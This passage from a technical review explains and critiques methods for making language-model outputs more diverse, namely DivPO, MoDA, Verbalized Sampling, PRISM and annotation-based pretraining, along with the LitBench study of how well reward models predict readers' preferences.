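With ρ at zero, as in ordinary DPO, the model learns to prefer the thief to the gibberish about the spoon. At 20 percent, the top group consists of the thief, the river and the rubber band, and the rubber band wins because it is the rarest. At 40 percent, the sandwich joins the top group and wins instead, although its reward is two points lower than the rubber band's. With no threshold, the model would learn to prefer the gibberish because it is the rarest answer.

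The river metaphor isn't in the pair at any of these settings, so training can reduce its share only indirectly, by making other answers more probable. The threshold is also relative, so even if all 100 metaphors in a pool are terrible, DivPO will still pick a winner from the top group.

DivPO treats an answer as rare if it is rare among the model's own answers. A model that nearly always calls time a river would get credit for calling it a thief, although people have been doing that for centuries. DivPO can therefore make a model less repetitive without making it more original by human standards.

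In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B invented people, each with a first name, birthplace and occupation in a fixed format. It named more than 10 percent of them Astrid. Every output in the right format counted as equally good, so the program drew both the preferred and the rejected answer from the valid outputs, and training could now directly make a common name less likely. Lanchantin and colleagues then collected 10,000 outputs from each model and divided the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of valid outputs.

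| Model | Different attributes, average | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Lanchantin and colleagues describe this as a 45.6 percent improvement over DPO, but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points. Their result is more than six times DPO's. Like Wallach and Kogan's score, the measure depends on sample size, because a model repeats itself more as it produces more outputs. Fewer than half of the untrained model's outputs were valid, so its 24.1 percent comes from a smaller sample and is inflated.

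The researchers also had the models list five keywords for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30 percent, DivPO produced 74.6 percent more distinct words than DPO, and its average reward was 6.4 percent lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words and used "witness" 11 times. The DivPO model's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average reward.

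The 74.6 percent increase is in keyword diversity, although the paper's summary describes it as story diversity. When the original Llama model turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories, those based on DivPO's keywords had only 15 percent more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and their reward was about 2 percent lower.

John Joon Young Chung and colleagues proposed a related method in 2025, which *Narrative Flattening* (2026) summarises as adding deviation terms to the DPO objective. The method gives a preference pair more weight in training the more its preferred answer differs from the other answers to the same prompt. Weighting lets a developer keep every pair, whereas DivPO uses one pair per prompt. But if the weight is the only change, a strange answer can count heavily after beating just one worse answer. This is a weaker safeguard than requiring the answer to rank near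 the top of the pool.

### Six roles and a quality gate

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, which trains one model to answer differently under different labels. The system prompt says "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on up to six, with no description of what any role is like. Each role answers the same request, and GRPO then trains the model on the six answers as a group. An answer's reward is

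a × quality + b × gate × distance − penalties

Here, a and b are fixed weights. Quality comes from a reward model and levels off for very good answers. Distance is how far the answer's embedding is from that of the most similar of the other five answers. The gate is 1 if the answer's reward-model score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so a poor answer earns nothing for being different. The penalties are for excessive length, switching to another language and faulty formatting.

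Each answer's bonus depends on its distance to the most similar answer, so one unusual answer doesn't raise the bonus for the whole group. If five roles call time a river and the sixth calls it a sandwich, only the sixth gets a large bonus. Using the average distance would also give the other five some credit for differing from the sixth.

To set the threshold, the researchers score five answers that the model gave to the same prompt before training:

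threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − mean score)

If those scores have a minimum of 2, a mean of 5 and a maximum of 7, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. An answer can therefore pass with a score well below the original model's average, though the quality term still gives better answers more reward. This threshold stays fixed as the model changes, unlike DivPO's.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B without reasoning. Diversity is the average distance between answers' embeddings, and each task has its own quality scale.

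| Task | Diversity: before, DivPO, MoDA | Quality: before, DivPO, MoDA |
|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench (open-ended requests) | 0.224, 0.380, 0.470 | 4.58, 4.87, 5.47 |
| HypoBench (scientific hypotheses) | 0.144, 0.198, 0.547 | 4.03, 3.89, 3.80 |
| PreScience (ideas for papers) | 0.155, 0.233, 0.176 | 4.25, 3.96, 3.96 |

MoDA improved both diversity and quality on NoveltyBench, gained a lot of diversity but lost a little quality on HypoBench, and did worse than DivPO on PreScience. On a fourth set of open-ended requests, diversity rose from 0.132 to 0.482. The quality figure reported alongside it rose from 62.9 to 73.2 percent, but this is accuracy on seven benchmarks, such as school mathematics, with the roles switched off. The model therefore kept its general abilities, but this figure doesn't measure whether the varied answers were good.

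The gate didn't always protect quality. When the model reasoned before answering, its diversity on NoveltyBench tripled, from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Removing quality from the reward produced the most varied answers of all, but the model's accuracy on the general benchmarks collapsed when it answered in its roles.

One example in the paper asks for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four had "night" in the title: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The model seems to have replaced one habit with another, and it is doubtful that all four books often appear in such lists.

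### Predicting what readers like

Both DivPO and MoDA rely on a reward model to distinguish good rare answers from bad ones. LitBench measures how well reward models and LLM judges do this for short stories. Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same prompt on a Reddit forum and counted the one with more upvotes as the winner. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in votes and a newer winner, so that the winner hadn't won just by being visible for longer. They also balanced the pairs for length, because the longer story had won 65 percent of the time.

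| Judge | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|
| Small open models, untrained | 56–60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge | 73% |
| Reward model trained to explain its choice first | 72% |
| Best reward models trained on 43,827 pairs | 78% |

The judge models are from early 2025, so current models may do better. No judge is likely to reach 100 percent, because readers disagree and votes depend on more than quality.

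Agreement was much lower on stories by language models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a trained reward model picked the best and the worst. People preferred the reward model's best story only 56.4 percent of the time, even though the two stories came from opposite ends of its ranking. The 64 stories may have been too alike for the choice to matter much, or the reward model may have learned distinctions that matter mainly in stories by people. Either way, a quality threshold based on such a model would let through many answers that readers don't like. The problem may be worse for rare answers, which look less like the reward model's training data.

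Readers don't always prefer the familiar story, though. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many of the losing stories felt dry. In one winner, a tyrant queen overcomes her opponents with absurd politeness. A reward model that learned these preferences well could reward surprising stories without measuring how rare they are.

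### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues attribute mode collapse partly to raters' preference for familiar text. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, addresses it without changing the model or its evaluators. The prompt asks the model for five answers and a probability for each. It can also ask for answers with a probability below a limit, such as 10 percent, and lowering that limit makes the answers more varied.

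Their explanation is that a model asked for one joke about coffee gives its most typical coffee joke, while a model asked for a distribution of jokes gives a varied set, because that is the most typical response to such a request. In one test, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for the names of American states were close to the names' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

The method produced poems, stories and jokes that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary prompting, measured by the distance between answers' embeddings. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

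| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities seem to matter more for poems and stories.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request to list every possible answer, and found that asking for probabilities added little or nothing. The score is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total, so a repeated answer adds nothing and a poor one adds little. With 200 answers to each open-ended question, GPT-4o scored 24.8 percent with the plain request and 17.5 percent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.1 and 25.5 percent. On simple questions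 with a fixed set of answers, adding probabilities to the plain request helped Llama slightly, but not GPT-4o.

The two studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues compared their prompt with a list of five, while Liu and colleagues compared it with a list as long as the model could make it. A model writing a long list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them. Average embedding distance can also rise when answers differ more in subject or style, even if the number of distinct good answers stays the same.

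Asking for a long list of answers increases variety but lowers quality. Across 18 models, Liu and colleagues found that asking for one answer at a time gave an average of 13.7 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality score of 4.9. Asking for all possible answers gave 27.8 distinct answers, but quality fell to 3.7. Answers also became shorter, and those later in a list tended to be worse.

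In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with training on long stories. They fine-tuned two small models on answers from several teachers, chosen to differ from one another, and added random noise to the models' input so that each noise sample would lead to a different answer. The models learned by imitation, with no reward for rarity. On two story benchmarks, Verbalized Sampling gave 1.4 to 1.9 times the diversity of ordinary prompting, close to the original claim. PRISM's diversity was within two points of that on a 100-point scale, and its stories scored 6 to 9 points higher for quality. Training may therefore produce better stories for developers who can retrain the model, but Verbalized Sampling needs only a prompt.

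### How much prompting can recover

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety in the Olmo 3 models "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", which would rule out prompting as a full remedy. They base this on an experiment in which they made the models answer without reasoning first. They didn't ask the models for varied or unusual answers, so the result is weak evidence about whether asking for them would help.

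Schaeffer and colleagues tested such prompts in their critique of the Artificial Hivemind study. They reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways, all fixed in advance, and tried each on 15 models and 12 topics. The strongest version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. It raised one measure of how many dimensions the answers' embeddings spread over from 13.8 to 44.8. It also produced the shortest answers, so extra length can't explain the gain.

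The effect on ideas was smaller. A language model labelled the main idea in each answer, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. The most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers the model could classify, but the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't establish whether the answers were any good. The prompts clearly changed the wording and imagery, but may have added few new ideas.

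The two studies also use different baselines. Schaeffer and colleagues compared an assistant with itself under a plainer prompt, whereas Karouzos and colleagues compared assistants with their base model. Prompting can make an assistant much more varied and still leave it far less varied than its base model.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much the stories varied in eight respects, such as setting, genre and the main character's name. Asking the assistant models to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one conversation, increased variety but didn't close the gap with the base models. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in one 70-billion-parameter model. After preference training, it kept 24 percent of its base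 model's diversity on poems under ordinary prompting and 67 percent with Verbalized Sampling.

Springer and colleagues recovered more variety by changing how models learn, without an evaluator that rewarded unusual answers. During pretraining, they put short notes on topic, genre and characters before each document, so the model learned to write a varied plan before the text. During fine-tuning, the model learned to answer from a given plan, but training ignored errors in the plan, which kept the model from copying the narrower choice of subjects in the fine-tuning data. On the story test, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85 percent of the gap with its base model.
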